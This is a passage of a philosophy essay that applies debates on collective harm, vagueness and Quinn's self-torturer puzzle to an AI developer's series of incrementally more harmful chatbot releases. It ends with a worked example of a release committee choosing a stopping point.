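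Without such evidence, the developer can't justify claiming that the line is probably at step nine or ten. It can't simply assume H/10 either, because treating all the steps as equally likely is also a claim about where the line is. Hedden thinks roughly equal probabilities suit people who know very little. He adds that they would be wrong if somebody had designed the system to keep the total away from the thresholds, as Richard might have done. A developer could make that argument if it set a safety margin and kept to it, but not if it moved the margin whenever a model got close.

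Under Parfit's principle, a developer that doesn't know the facts may escape blame, but under Kagan's approach it is still running the risk. Research would not make the ten releases safer on average, but if the developer learned exactly which one would trigger H, it could hold that one back. The value of the research is the harm it allows the developer to avoid, minus whatever users lose by not getting that model.

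In Kagan's sum, g is the benefit of a release. Suppose that each of the ten releases does as much good as preventing 50 injuries, and that H is again a thousand injuries. If the line is equally likely to be at any step, each release has an expected harm of 100 injuries and none should go ahead. If the line is probably at step nine or ten, the expected harm is about six injuries for each of the first eight releases, which can go ahead, and 475 for each of the last two, which should not. The benefit has to be measured against a real alternative. Kagan compares an act with one that avoids the risk, even if the alternative brings less good. For a developer, that could mean releasing the same model a month later without the harmful change. The benefit is then one month's use, which may do much less good than preventing 50 injuries.

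The sum also requires putting the benefits and harms on one scale. Chappell notes that how they compare depends on details such as how long a harm lasts. A tiny increase in pain that goes on for decades may outweigh the pleasure of a short massage, and some people would give extra weight to harm that falls on those who are already badly off. In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) point out that people who aren't consequentialists can use expected harm too. Someone who believes that harming people is worse than failing to help them can, for example, count each injury double and still multiply by the probability. A release expected to cause 100 injuries would then need to do as much good as preventing 200.

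### Whether there is always a trigger

These calculations all assume that there is a line, and the harmless torturers seem to be a case without one. Kagan's version has one victim and a machine with a thousand switches. Each switch adds a little current, and the victim cannot tell whether one more or one fewer is on. Unlike Parfit, Kagan finds it hard to believe that pain can get worse unnoticed, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. If 778 switches feel exactly like 777, the last switch did no harm. If the same is true of every switch, no torturer had any chance of doing harm, and the expected-harm formula gives zero for each of them. So Kagan tries to prove that such a machine is impossible.

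Kagan imagines asking the victim whether he is in pain. With no switches on, the victim says no. If no single switch makes a difference to how he feels, he must give the same answer with one switch on, then with two, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand switches on he is in agony and says yes. His answer must change at some point, and Kagan concludes that the victim feels different at that point, so at least one switch, and probably many, must trigger a change in how he feels.

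The change can be very slight. A confident "no" might become a hesitant one, or the victim might report mild discomfort eleven times out of a hundred instead of ten, which is the size of one step in the ten-step series. As Voorhoeve and Binmore also suggest, the victim may miss the change when he compares two neighbouring settings directly but notice it when he compares each of them with a third. For example, 66 switches might feel the same to him as none, but 67 might feel different. Similarly, people who cannot tell this week's chatbot from last week's may be able to tell it from last year's, so developers could compare every new model with the same old one to see roughly when the difference appears.

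Chappell similarly argued in *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) that if the first and last states in a series feel different, then logically some two neighbouring states must feel different too. This is hard to deny. Kagan claims only that some grain must make the pile look different, not that he has solved the sorites paradox.

It is less clear that a change in the victim's answers proves that his pain has changed. Hedden agrees with Kagan's critic Julia Nefsky that the current might change his answers in some other way, for instance by damaging his body. Two states might also feel different but be equally painful, just as two paintings can look different but be equally beautiful.

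Hedden therefore leaves the reports out of his argument. He argues, much as Parfit did about the water cart, that "exactly as painful as" is transitive, like "exactly as tall as", so at least one switch must change the amount of pain. This seems to be a better argument than Kagan's, but it doesn't guarantee, as Kagan wanted, that the victim can detect the change in his own pain if he compares the settings carefully enough. Hedden accepts this. He says an animal's severe pains matter more than its slight ones, even if the animal can't judge whether one pain is worse than another.

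### Steps that are neither better nor worse

Hedden thinks both parts of Kagan's view are strictly false but that consequentialists can repair them. One part is that expected harm counts against the act in every triggering case. In Hedden's counterexample, infinitely many people each have a switch. If infinitely many flip theirs, everyone goes to hell, and otherwise everyone goes to heaven. No single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each flip has an expected harm of zero. Developers can't rely on this counterexample, because they make only finitely many releases.

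The other part of Kagan's argument is the claim that all these cases have a trigger, and Hedden's objection to it is more relevant to AI. Two options are "on a par" if neither is better than the other and they are not exactly equal. A job in philosophy and a job in journalism might be on a par. If they were exactly equal, an extra $100 would make the philosophy job the better one, but that seems too little to settle the choice. Hedden imagines a torture machine that alternates between throbbing and burning pain as the intensity rises, so that each setting is on a par with the one before. The last setting is much worse than the first, but no single step makes things worse. A series of AI models could easily be like this, since a new model is often better in some ways and worse in others, and there may be no exact rate at which better medical answers make up for more flattery.

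His repair uses a rule called Prospectism. Where two outcomes are on a par, we can fill in the missing comparison by ranking one above the other or treating them as equal, as long as we respect all the clear comparisons. Prospectism permits an act only if, on at least one way of filling in all the missing comparisons, no alternative has a higher expected value.

Suppose you are one of ten torturers and have no idea how many of the other nine will flip their switches. The total number of flips is equally likely to be any number from zero to nine if you don't flip yours, and any number from one to ten if you do. The totals from one to nine are just as likely either way, so your flip only replaces a 1 in 10 chance that nobody flips with a 1 in 10 chance that everybody does. Since ten flips are clearly worse than none, flipping is wrong under Prospectism, however we fill in the gaps. The expected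 loss is a tenth of the difference between the best and worst outcomes, which is H/10 again, even though no step in the series was a trigger.

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield defends a rival to Prospectism that permits you to flip, because you can be certain that flipping will not make the outcome worse. Hedden does not claim to have settled the dispute. His repair also depends on your not knowing what the others will do. He says that if you knew exactly how many would flip, Prospectism would permit you to flip too. The repair could therefore apply to a developer that does not know its rivals' plans. But a developer considering the ninth release in its own series knows that it has already made eight. If each model is on a par with the one before, and the developer compares only those two, Prospectism permits every release in turn, including the last.

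## Nefsky's reply: vague harms with no triggering step

Kagan tried to prove that at least one switch on the torture machine must make the victim feel worse. In a 2011 reply, the philosopher Julia Nefsky argued that his proof fails because he treats a sorites series as if it had to contain a sharp step. If she is right, Kagan hasn't ruled out harms that build up without starting at any particular step. The expected-harm formula cannot be used to fault anyone for contributing to such a harm.

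### Two versions of Kagan's proof

According to Barnett's *No Free Lunch*, Nefsky separates a direct version of the proof from a behavioural one. The direct version does not rely on the victim's answers. If no single switch made his pain worse, he would feel none even with a thousand switches on. He does feel pain, so some switch must make it worse. Nefsky objects that this is just a sorites argument presented as a proof that vague boundaries are impossible. The same reasoning would show that the loss of one particular hair makes a man bald. That may be true, but it is a controversial view about vague words, and Kagan would have to defend it before relying on it.

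The behavioural version relies on the victim's answer changing at some switch. Nefsky accepts that it must change, but asks why we should think the victim's reports match his sensations perfectly. If they don't, his answer could change suddenly while his pain changes gradually.

Nefsky compares him to a machine that displays voltage only in whole kilovolts, while somebody raises the voltage a billionth of a volt at a time. Once the voltage is within the machine's margin of error, the display could change from 0 to 1 at any moment, and when it changes probably depends on something like a vibration. She concludes that we cannot say the display would have stayed at 0 without the last increase. Chappell's *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) replies that she confuses the latest increase with the one that made the difference. Given the vibration that actually occurred, there must be some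 lowest voltage at which the display would have changed, so some increase was needed, even if it came before the last one.

Chappell seems to be right about the display. But this gives us a trigger only for the display, or for the victim's answer, and Nefsky doubts that the answer shows exactly when the pain changed. How much this matters for AI depends on the harm. If the harm is a definite event, such as a crisis service turning a caller away, Chappell's argument applies directly because the event itself is what we care about. If the harm is a slow loss of confidence that researchers measure with a survey, a sudden jump in the results doesn't show that confidence fell suddenly.

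Nefsky thinks overfishing may be a real non-triggering case. If every angler in a village takes one fish too many, the fish population can no longer replenish itself. Kagan suggests that removing some particular fish triggers this. Nefsky replies that there may be no exact point at which a healthy population becomes an unhealthy one.

### Step six and the theories of vagueness

The sixth release in the ten-step series, which raises the rate of harmful encouragement from 55% to 56%, can serve as a test. Suppose the harm is a gradual loss of people's confidence in their own judgement and grows with this rate. The claim that the public is seriously harmed is clearly false after the third step and clearly true after the ninth. After each of steps four to eight, it is neither clearly true nor clearly false.

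This could be unclear in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes borderline questions whose answers we lack the means to find from those that have no answer. If step six is borderline only in the first, weaker sense, the developer should do more research. Nefsky's challenge is about the second, stronger sense, and what to say about it depends on which theory of vagueness is correct.

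Epistemicists, who believe that vague terms have sharp but undiscoverable boundaries, deny that the stronger sense exists. On their view, one of the steps from four to nine takes the public across the boundary of "seriously harmed". If all six steps are equally likely to do so, step six has a 1 in 6 chance of crossing it. An epistemicist can then fault the release for running that risk, much as Kagan faults the shopper. However, the harm risked may be much smaller than the whole of the serious harm. A large new harm began when the crisis services ran out of capacity, but here the public is only slightly worse off at 56% than at 55%, even if the boundary of "seriously harmed" falls between them. Anyone who multiplies the whole of the serious harm by one sixth must explain why crossing that boundary matters so much when it makes people only slightly worse off.

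Theories with three truth values add "indefinite" to "true" and "false". The claim that the public is seriously harmed goes from false to indefinite at step four, and from indefinite to true at step nine. Both changes are sharp, but neither happens at step six, where the claim is indefinite before and after. A developer that knew this could say that its sixth release didn't change the claim's truth value. If it didn't know where the indefinite stretch began and ended, we could still fault it for taking a risk.

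Replacing one sharp boundary with two may seem odd. The philosopher Michael Tye tried to avoid having two sharp boundaries by holding that it is itself vague whether the words "true", "false" and "indefinite" have vague boundaries. Gross (2007), in *Trivalent semantics and the vaguely vague*, agrees with Tye's critic Rosanna Keefe that this does not work, because Tye cannot then defend the claims about valid reasoning that his theory needs.

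Supervaluationists hold that a claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise. Each way of making "seriously harmed" precise puts the boundary at one of the steps from four to nine, so it is true that some step took the public across that boundary. But only some of them put it at step six, so on the usual version of the theory, the claim that step six took the public across is neither true nor false. Roberts (2013), in *Supervaluationism without Gaps*, argues that the theory's main idea doesn't require such gaps between truth and falsity. Either way, supervaluationists have no definite ground for saying that the sixth release, rather than the fifth or seventh, brought about serious harm.

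Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that these three are our best theories of vagueness and that each implies a threshold in every case of collective harm. If a triggering case needs only such a threshold, there may be no non-triggering cases. Gunnemyr agrees that Nefsky found serious faults in Kagan's argument, but thinks she did not show that its conclusion is false.

But Gunnemyr raises another problem for Kagan, that the threshold may be imperceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it may then do no harm that matters. One could defend Kagan by assuming that "cannot perceive the difference between" is transitive. This is controversial, and colour samples seem to be a counterexample, since each can look the same as its neighbour while the first and last look different. One could also compare both settings with a third, as Kagan suggested, but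 Gunnemyr doubts that such a comparison is always available. If he is right, and only perceptible harm counts, we could not fault step six even if we learned that the threshold was there.

### Harms that come in degrees

Chappell thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to where the vague word applies. In the fishing case, what matters is how well the fish reproduce, and each fish the anglers take (or every few fish, if there are small thresholds) makes this slightly worse. Only the point at which we stop calling the population healthy is vague. He argues that the world is precise at its most basic level and that vagueness comes from our descriptions of it. Since what matters morally is the world and not the descriptions, he concludes that what matters isn't vague.

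On this view we can fault step six for whatever harm it adds. More users now get encouragement for harmful plans, and perhaps people in general trust their own judgement slightly less. Whether this amounts to "serious harm" to the public makes no difference, and step six is no worse than step one if both add the same amount of harm. The release may still be justified if it does enough good.

A commenter on Chappell's post objects with an example from Nefsky. Two people have an equal claim to millions of gallons of water, and one gets a single drop more. This hardly seems unfair, so perhaps fairness requires only a roughly equal division. But "roughly equal" is vague. Chappell answers that each extra drop may make the division very slightly less fair, or that there may be a sharp moral line we cannot find.

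His premise that the world is precise is also open to dispute. Richardson (2024), in *Social construction and indeterminacy*, argues that the social world itself is partly indeterminate because the way people construct it is. If so, the premise is less secure for harm to an institution than for harm to fish. It could be indeterminate, for example, whether people still treat a court as having authority. Even then, the institution will often lose support by degrees, and Chappell can count each loss.

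### Barnett's staircase

Barnett tries to show that tiny contributions matter without using a sorites series or anyone's reports of pain. He imagines a staircase with a thirsty traveller on each of its ten thousand steps. The canteen on the first step holds one drop of water, the second holds two, and so on up to ten thousand drops, or a pint. Before anyone drinks, the traveller at the bottom suggests that everyone else move down a step while she goes to the top. She would gain 9,999 drops and each of the others would lose one. If a single drop can never affect anyone's thirst, the move helps her and leaves the others no worse off, so it must reduce the total suffering. But afterwards there is still one traveller on each step. If all of them feel thirst in the same way, the total suffering cannot have changed. Barnett concludes that one drop can affect how much someone suffers.

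Barnett also imagines that someone has shared out 5,000 pints among the travellers in the best possible way. Taking one drop from everyone who has any yields at least half a pint, which could go to someone who still needs it. If the lost drops did no harm, this would improve on a distribution that was already the best possible. He admits that this argument is weaker, because someone who thinks suffering is imprecise may deny that any distribution is the best.

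Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson (2021), in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, think they can strengthen Barnett's argument and use it to show that "suffers equally" is transitive. They also suggest that his opponents could avoid the argument by rejecting a Pareto principle, which holds, roughly, that a change is an improvement overall if it helps somebody and makes nobody worse off. That principle is a lot to give up in order to say that a drop of water never matters.

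Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, avoids comparing groups of people by using a lottery with a single victim. To adapt this to AI models, suppose a developer will give one user a model at random by drawing a ball numbered from one to ten. Under the old plan, she gets the model whose number matches the ball. Under the new plan, she gets the next model in the series, so ball one gives her the second model and ball ten gives her the eleventh. If no model is worse for her than the one before, the new plan can't leave her worse off, whichever ball the developer draws. Yet all it does is replace a 1 in 10 chance of the first model with a 1 in 10 chance of the eleventh, which is clearly bad for her.

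Elga infers that we cannot accept both that no step makes things worse and that an act is permissible whenever it is certain not to make the only affected person worse off. Schoenfield uses a principle of the second kind to defend flipping the switch. A developer therefore can't rely on both claims to excuse its releases. But Elga also notes that, on some views of vagueness, it can be false that no step makes things worse even though it isn't true of any particular step that it makes things worse. His argument therefore doesn't show that step six did any harm. Barnett's conclusion gives the developer a reason to take seriously the possibility that it did, and unless the developer knows more about where the harm occurs, it again has to estimate an expected harm.

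A defender of the release could concede that it did harm but argue that the harm matters less because it is spread so thinly. Barnett discusses Alex Voorhoeve's view that a weak claim counts against a stronger one only if a person would be permitted to put her own weak claim ahead of someone else's strong one. Presumably nobody may put avoiding a little extra flattery ahead of saving another person's life. So if step six also brought better medical answers that saved a few lives, the slight losses of a million users might not count against it at all on this view. The defence is weaker for the series as a whole, because the same users bear all ten losses, and their claims against the total may be strong enough to count.

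### When nothing settles whether a release did harm

Pummer, in *Vagueness and Making a Difference*, finds epistemicism tempting but tries to fault individual acts without it. He suggests that if it is indeterminate whether an act makes the world worse, that indeterminacy is itself a reason against the act. He imagines a choice between two processes. The first leaves you as well off as you are now, and it is indeterminate whether the second does the same or makes you suffer horribly for decades. It seems sensible to avoid the second, even if there is no hidden fact about what it would do to you. Likewise, on this view, the developer has a reason against step six even if it is indeterminate whether that step brought about serious harm.

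Pummer also takes seriously a rival view, on which it is then indeterminate whether there is any reason against the act. Bernstein, in *Causal and Moral Indeterminacy*, similarly concludes that if it is indeterminate whether one thing caused another, it can be indeterminate whether anyone is morally responsible for the result. It would then be indeterminate whether we can fault the sixth release. Pummer thinks the rival view would still give some guidance in easy choices. If neither of two acts has anything in its favour, and only one of them has even an indeterminate reason against it, you should do the other. A developer that could make the same improvements without the extra encouragement should therefore do so. Pummer accepts that the choice is harder when other things are not equal, for instance when the harmful change also makes the model better at its job.

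*Difference-Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, a recent paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, tries to fault such acts directly. It considers cases in which there is no fact about whether the combined effect is harmful, or about whether one contribution plays any causal role in it. It argues that people still have a reason to refrain from acts that make harm "more secure", although other reasons may outweigh it.

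Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, explains the same idea in terms of how close an outcome is to happening. Suppose walkers might ruin a lawn by taking a shortcut across it. Each crossing brings the lawn closer to ruin, even if no single crossing ruins it. In the ten-step series, the public is four steps from being clearly seriously harmed when the rate is 55%, and three steps when it is 56%. The sixth release has therefore made that outcome more secure, wherever the boundary of "seriously harmed" is, and even if there is no boundary.

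This seems a more natural way to describe step six than saying it had a 1 in 6 chance of being the trigger. It is less clear why closeness should matter by itself. If the developer will certainly stop after step six, the clearly harmful outcome will never happen, and no one is better off if it is four steps away instead of three. If the developer might continue, the shorter distance may make that outcome more likely, but then ordinary risk seems to explain much of the reason against taking the step. The paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* holds that the reason remains even where the act doesn't affect the probability of harm in any straightforward way. This is the hardest part of the view to accept.

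Gunnemyr also distinguishes having a reason not to do something from being blameworthy for the outcome. He thinks a person is blameworthy for an outcome only if it came about partly because of their poor quality of will, for example because they did not care enough about the people affected. A developer that looked carefully for harm and missed it might have had a reason not to make the sixth release and still not be blameworthy for what followed. A developer that saw the trend and didn't care would be blameworthy.

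### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, says this vindicates the ordinary reason to pour your pint into the water cart, which is that it could help. She adds that some causal contributions don't help because they are superfluous.

Roughly, Nefsky's test is whether the outcome might still fail to come about, at least partly because too few people act in this way. In the usual version of the water cart story, the men may stay thirsty because too few people give their pints, so yours could help. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she contrasts this with a version in which a perfectly reliable machine will fill whatever space is left in the cart. The men will then get all the water they need whatever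 anyone gives, so your pint would be useless. She calls the usual version an open case and the other a closed one. In the 2023 paper, she doesn't commit to an exact test for when a contribution stops being superfluous.

She also gives an example of a contribution that is plainly superfluous. Two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by has a ten-dollar bill, another has a five, and a third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars. Adding the quarter brings the total to $15.25, which still buys three. The quarter adds to the money in the machine, but it does nothing for the hikers. (If there were four people with a quarter each, their coins could together buy a fourth bar, and then each quarter could help.)

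Nefsky uses this example against Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren. They hold that adding to whatever brings about a good outcome makes you a participant in the group that causes it, and that this gives you a reason to add to it. On their view, you have a reason to put in the useless quarter. And if participation is all that matters, you could participate in filling the water cart by giving one drop and keeping the rest of your pint, even though the men would stay thirsty if everyone did that.

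Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, makes a related objection to the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who counts people as participants if they intend to do their part in a joint project. Kutz gives the example of two friends on a picnic. While one is fetching drinks, the other spreads the blanket on a flower bed and ruins it. The friend who fetched the drinks may owe the gardener an apology, but she did nothing wrong. Similarly, a company that worked with others on a chatbot might owe something to the people the chatbot harmed, but this would not show that the company's own release was wrong. Nefsky thinks participation can matter morally, but only once we have explained how the individual act could affect the outcome.

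The sixth release passes Nefsky's test if the developer and its rivals might still stop in time. In that case the public may never become clearly seriously harmed, partly because too few releases of this kind occur, and the sixth release could help to bring that harm about. The developer therefore has a reason against the release even if it is not a trigger. If the harm is already certain whatever anyone does, the sixth release is superfluous and the reason disappears. A developer can't make the harm certain just by planning to continue, since it can change its plans.

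Nefsky does not think everything is permitted in closed cases. In the harmless torturers case, she feels that even the last torturer has some reason not to turn the dial, when the full harm is inevitable. But she treats this as a separate problem, which George the chemist also faces, about why people should avoid being a cause of harm that will happen anyway.

Fanciullo objects to her account in *The Psychological Basis of Collective Action* by changing the water cart story so that you are the only person with a pint. A machine will either release 9,999 pints into the cart or release nothing. You are as confident that the machine will release its water as you were in the original story that enough people would give theirs. Fanciullo thinks almost everyone will agree that your pint is now pointless, although the chance that the men get enough water is the same as before. He doubts that this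 is because one machine has replaced thousands of people, and he also considers a version with 9,999 machines that each hold a pint.

Nefsky's test seems to give the wrong answer here. The men may stay thirsty for lack of water, so your pint seems as useful as it was in the original story. She could perhaps reply that only a lack of people giving pints matters, and that a machine does not count, but she would need to explain why the men's thirst depends on who supplies the water. In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo concludes that problem cases for Nefsky's account may show that we have no reason to help in any case. Even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, Fanciullo argues, it cannot be the one Nefsky identifies. Fanciullo proposes instead that people are obligated to form a certain attitude, and that once they do, each of their acts would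 make a difference.

The objection is most relevant to a small developer. Suppose nearly everyone uses one large company's chatbot, and the public will be seriously harmed only if that company makes its model more encouraging of harmful plans. A small rival's sixth release is then much like the single pint beside the machine, and it is hard to see what holding back would achieve. The objection does not help a large developer that makes all ten releases itself, because it also decides whether the other nine happen.

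It is also unclear how much weight the reason should have. Nefsky accepts that an account of these cases should give people a much stronger reason to add a pint than to add a single molecule, so a release that adds two points should presumably count for more than one that adds a single point. But if step six makes no difference to how much anyone suffers, the developer has no amount of suffering to weigh against the good that the release does. It would know that it had a reason to hold the model back, but not whether better medical answers outweighed that reason.

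## Quinn's self-torturer: one developer taking many small steps

The torturers, shoppers and anglers in the earlier examples each add a little to a harm that many people cause together. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case in which one man makes every contribution and is the only person harmed.

The self-torturer agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try out the settings and compare them, and then the dial returns to where it was. He can then leave it there or move it up by one. Each move up earns him $10,000, and he can never move the dial back down.

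If the self-torturer reaches the highest setting, he collects $10 million, but by then he is in so much pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. Each week, though, he seems to have what Quinn calls a "clear and repeatable reason" to go on, since he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. Quinn thinks most of us are like this man in some way. We enjoy one more bite of food, and it won't make us look fatter, but many bites will.

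### Preferences that run in a circle

The self-torturer prefers the higher of any two neighbouring settings, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains why these preferences cannot be transitive. If they were, he would prefer 1,000 to 0, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on. So wherever he stops, there is another setting he would rather have stopped at.

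People can arrive at such preferences naturally. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Jay prefers a very stimulating job with low pay to a fairly stimulating job with decent pay, because the pay difference is too small to matter. For the same reason, he prefers the fairly stimulating job to a dull one with very high pay. But he prefers the dull job to the very stimulating one, because the pay difference between those two is too big to ignore.

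The usual argument against such preferences is that they make people easy to exploit. Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time he trades for a computer he prefers. If he starts with computer C and $100, after three trades he has computer C and $97. Nobody exploits the self-torturer this way, and he gets rich. But by choosing what he prefers every week, he still ends up in a situation he finds unacceptable.

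Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that the self-torturer must decide at each step whether the money makes up for the extra pain, as well as whether the pain is still bearable. This makes the puzzle more than a sorites paradox about where bearable pain ends. A release committee likewise has to decide whether a new model's improvements are worth one more percentage point of harmful encouragement, as well as whether the model is still acceptable.

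### Whether some step must be a bad bargain

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy object that the steps must differ in felt pain. In their version, which Tenenbaum and Raffman retell, the man tries the settings many times and describes how each one feels. As with Kagan's victim, if he calls the higher of two neighbouring settings "moderately painful" slightly more often than the lower one, that would be evidence that it hurts more. They conclude that at some point the extra pain will no longer be worth the money.

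Quinn wanted a case in which no one could tell two neighbouring settings apart, even by comparing each with a third. Tenenbaum and Raffman, who otherwise defend his puzzle, show that no such case is possible. If setting 0 feels the same as setting 1, it would also have to feel the same as setting 2, then setting 3, and eventually setting 1,000.

In *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, Budolfson (2024) describes how an orthodox theorist of rational choice would use this. An extra $10,000 is worth less to the man as he gets richer, while each step might add the same amount of pain. The best setting is then the last one at which the extra money is worth more than the extra pain. Economists find the best level of pollution in the same way. The arithmetic supports this view if we can measure money and pain on one scale, because the change in value from setting 0 to setting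 1,000 is then the sum of a thousand smaller changes. If that sum is negative, at least one of the changes must be negative.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with the example of a smoker. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, and no damage builds up, so every cigarette is the same gamble. If the smoker's preferences don't change, the orthodox theory seems to allow only smoking every cigarette or smoking none. But Tenenbaum and Raffman think it can be reasonable to smoke a few and then quit.

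The example also applies to releases. If each of ten releases had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the ten together would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one. A developer might accept two or three such risks and refuse ten. An orthodox theorist would say that if the first risk was worth taking, so was the tenth.

Single choices are also a problem for the orthodox view. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is already at the level where the self-torturer ought to stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Accepting seems reasonable. Budolfson describes a harder case, in which you know you are at the best setting and can take one more step for $10,000, with no further offers to follow. Many people would still think it rational to take the money, though it is irrational on the orthodox view.

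### Making a plan and keeping to it

Quinn thinks the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it, even though he will want to go one step further when he gets there. This answer depends on when it is rational to revise an earlier intention, a question White (2015) also takes up in *The Problem of Self-Torture*. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks you should keep to a plan if you can expect to regret abandoning it. He thinks a self-torturer who planned to stop at 25 but goes past it can expect to slide all the way to 1,000, because the self-torturer has little reason to keep to any later decision.

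Tenenbaum and Raffman do not see why he should expect that. A rational person knows the last setting is unacceptable, so he has good reason to think he will stop before it. Suppose he plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26. He has more money than he planned and feels no worse, and 26 is still an acceptable setting, so it is hard to say what he did wrong.

Budolfson raises a more practical difficulty. Someone who tries a setting for a few minutes does not learn what it would be like to live with that pain, or with that much money. So a person at setting 0 has little idea which stopping point would be good.

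### Projects that no single act completes

Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution starts from ordinary projects such as writing a book. The standard for a good enough book is vague, and no particular minute of writing is necessary to finish it. You could always read one more newspaper article first, but if you did so every time you felt like it, you would never write the book.

They contrast writing a book with buying milk on the way home, when you will pass seven shops that sell it. If you have walked past six, you have to stop at the seventh. There is no such last chance when you are writing a book. You have to write often enough, and you are permitted to write even when you would rather do something else, but there is no particular moment at which you must.

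The self-torturer has two projects of this kind, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. The first rules out stopping at the beginning, and the second rules out going to the end. In between, he may stop at any acceptable setting. If he goes too far, his conduct as a whole is irrational, although no single turn of the dial is. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality".

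Chappell doubts that people have vague projects, and in *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) he argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, and that it would be strange for a writer to aim at some vague level of sufficiency. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's case against orthodox theory fails because they have not shown that the self-torturer's puzzle is independent of the sorites paradox.

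Chappell seems to be right about pain, since less of it is better at every level. But he agrees with Tenenbaum and Raffman that nobody should go all the way to 1,000. They disagree about whether any particular step along the way was a mistake.

### Judging the policy instead of the release

The self-torturer is a better model for one developer's series of releases than Parfit's harmless torturers, because the same agent takes every step. So we can ask whether the developer had a defensible policy for the whole series, even if we can't fault any one release.

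"Release the new model if it is not noticeably worse than the last one" is a bad policy because it has no stopping point. We can criticise the developer for following it as early as the first release, even if that release does more good than harm. We can do so without settling disputes about vagueness, such as whether the sixth step crossed some boundary.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets each step he has taken, blames an accident for his pain and has no reason to expect further offers, so he seems reasonable every time he accepts the money. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor, and throws away the older results, knows almost as little about the series as he does. But it chose to throw those results away and knows it will release more models, so it does not have his excuse.

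The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied the puzzle to pollution and similar harms in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005). People often blame environmental damage on conflicts of interest, in which each person gains at the expense of others. Andreou argues that even a unified group without such conflicts can ruin its surroundings by following preferences that are well informed and easy to understand. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) finds similar reasoning in Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that global warming is not his fault. He reasons that a drive for fun in a gas-guzzling car gives him some pleasure and normally does no meaningful harm.

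If Andreou is right, a company with no rivals could make all ten releases for the same reasons, so competition between AI developers is not the only possible cause of a harmful series. An agreement between rivals to slow down would then be enough only if it also required each company to assess its own releases as a series.

In her later book *Choosing Well* (2023), which Budolfson discusses, Andreou suggests that we can rank categories of outcomes as well as single outcomes. On this view, the self-torturer is irrational if he ends up with a terrible outcome when a great one was available, even if he can't say which of the great ones is best. A release committee could agree that 54% and 55% are both acceptable and that 60% is not, without deciding which of the first two is better.

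### When other people bear the harm

The self-torturer gets both the money and the pain, so his own interests eventually give him a reason to stop. A developer gets the revenue from its releases, while its users bear most of the harm. If it considers only its own profits, and the harm never loses it customers or leads to lawsuits, it prefers each release to the one before and the tenth to all the others, so its preferences aren't circular. Such a developer can pursue its own ends sensibly without stopping, so the case against it has to rest on what it owes its users.

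The self-torturer is also entitled to decide how much pain he will accept for money, and he can try out the settings first. A developer has no similar right to decide for its users. Tenenbaum and Raffman let the self-torturer stop at any setting he finds acceptable, but for a developer the acceptable range should depend on what users could reasonably agree to. In the ten-step series, users can't tell one model from the next, so their continued use of the chatbot is poor evidence that they have agreed to anything.

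The benefits and harms of a release may also go to different users, whereas Quinn's self-torturer gets both the $10,000 and the extra pain. Better medical answers may help one person while the extra encouragement leads another to carry out a harmful plan, and nothing compensates the second person. A developer that simply adds up the benefits and harms over all its users treats them as one person.

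### Why stop after the fifth release?

Suppose that each release in the ten-step series brings a fixed benefit of 10 units, and that one more percentage point of harmful encouragement always looks too small to outweigh it. Every comparison with the previous model then favours release. But suppose that the harm actually grows with each step, from 2 units for the first release to 4 for the second and 20 for the tenth. The totals depend on where the developer stops:

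| Last release made | Rate of encouragement | Total benefit | Total harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 53% | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Fourth | 54% | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Fifth | 55% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Sixth | 56% | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Eighth | 58% | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Tenth | 60% | 100 | 110 | −10 |

The committee doesn't know the harm figures, but it decides in advance to stop after the fifth release. When asked why it didn't choose the fourth or the sixth, it has no good answer. There may be reasons for choosing roughly a certain number, but they are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher or lower one, a point the University of Reading article makes about the self-torturer.

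The committee can still justify having the rule. In this example, stopping after the fourth release is as good as stopping after the fifth, and stopping after the sixth is only 2 units worse. Having no stopping point is 30 units worse. The best stopping point is hard to identify because the points near it are almost equally good, so choosing one of those instead does little harm. This would not be true if a large harm began suddenly at one step, as when the crisis services ran out of capacity. The committee should then stop well before the earliest step where that might happen.

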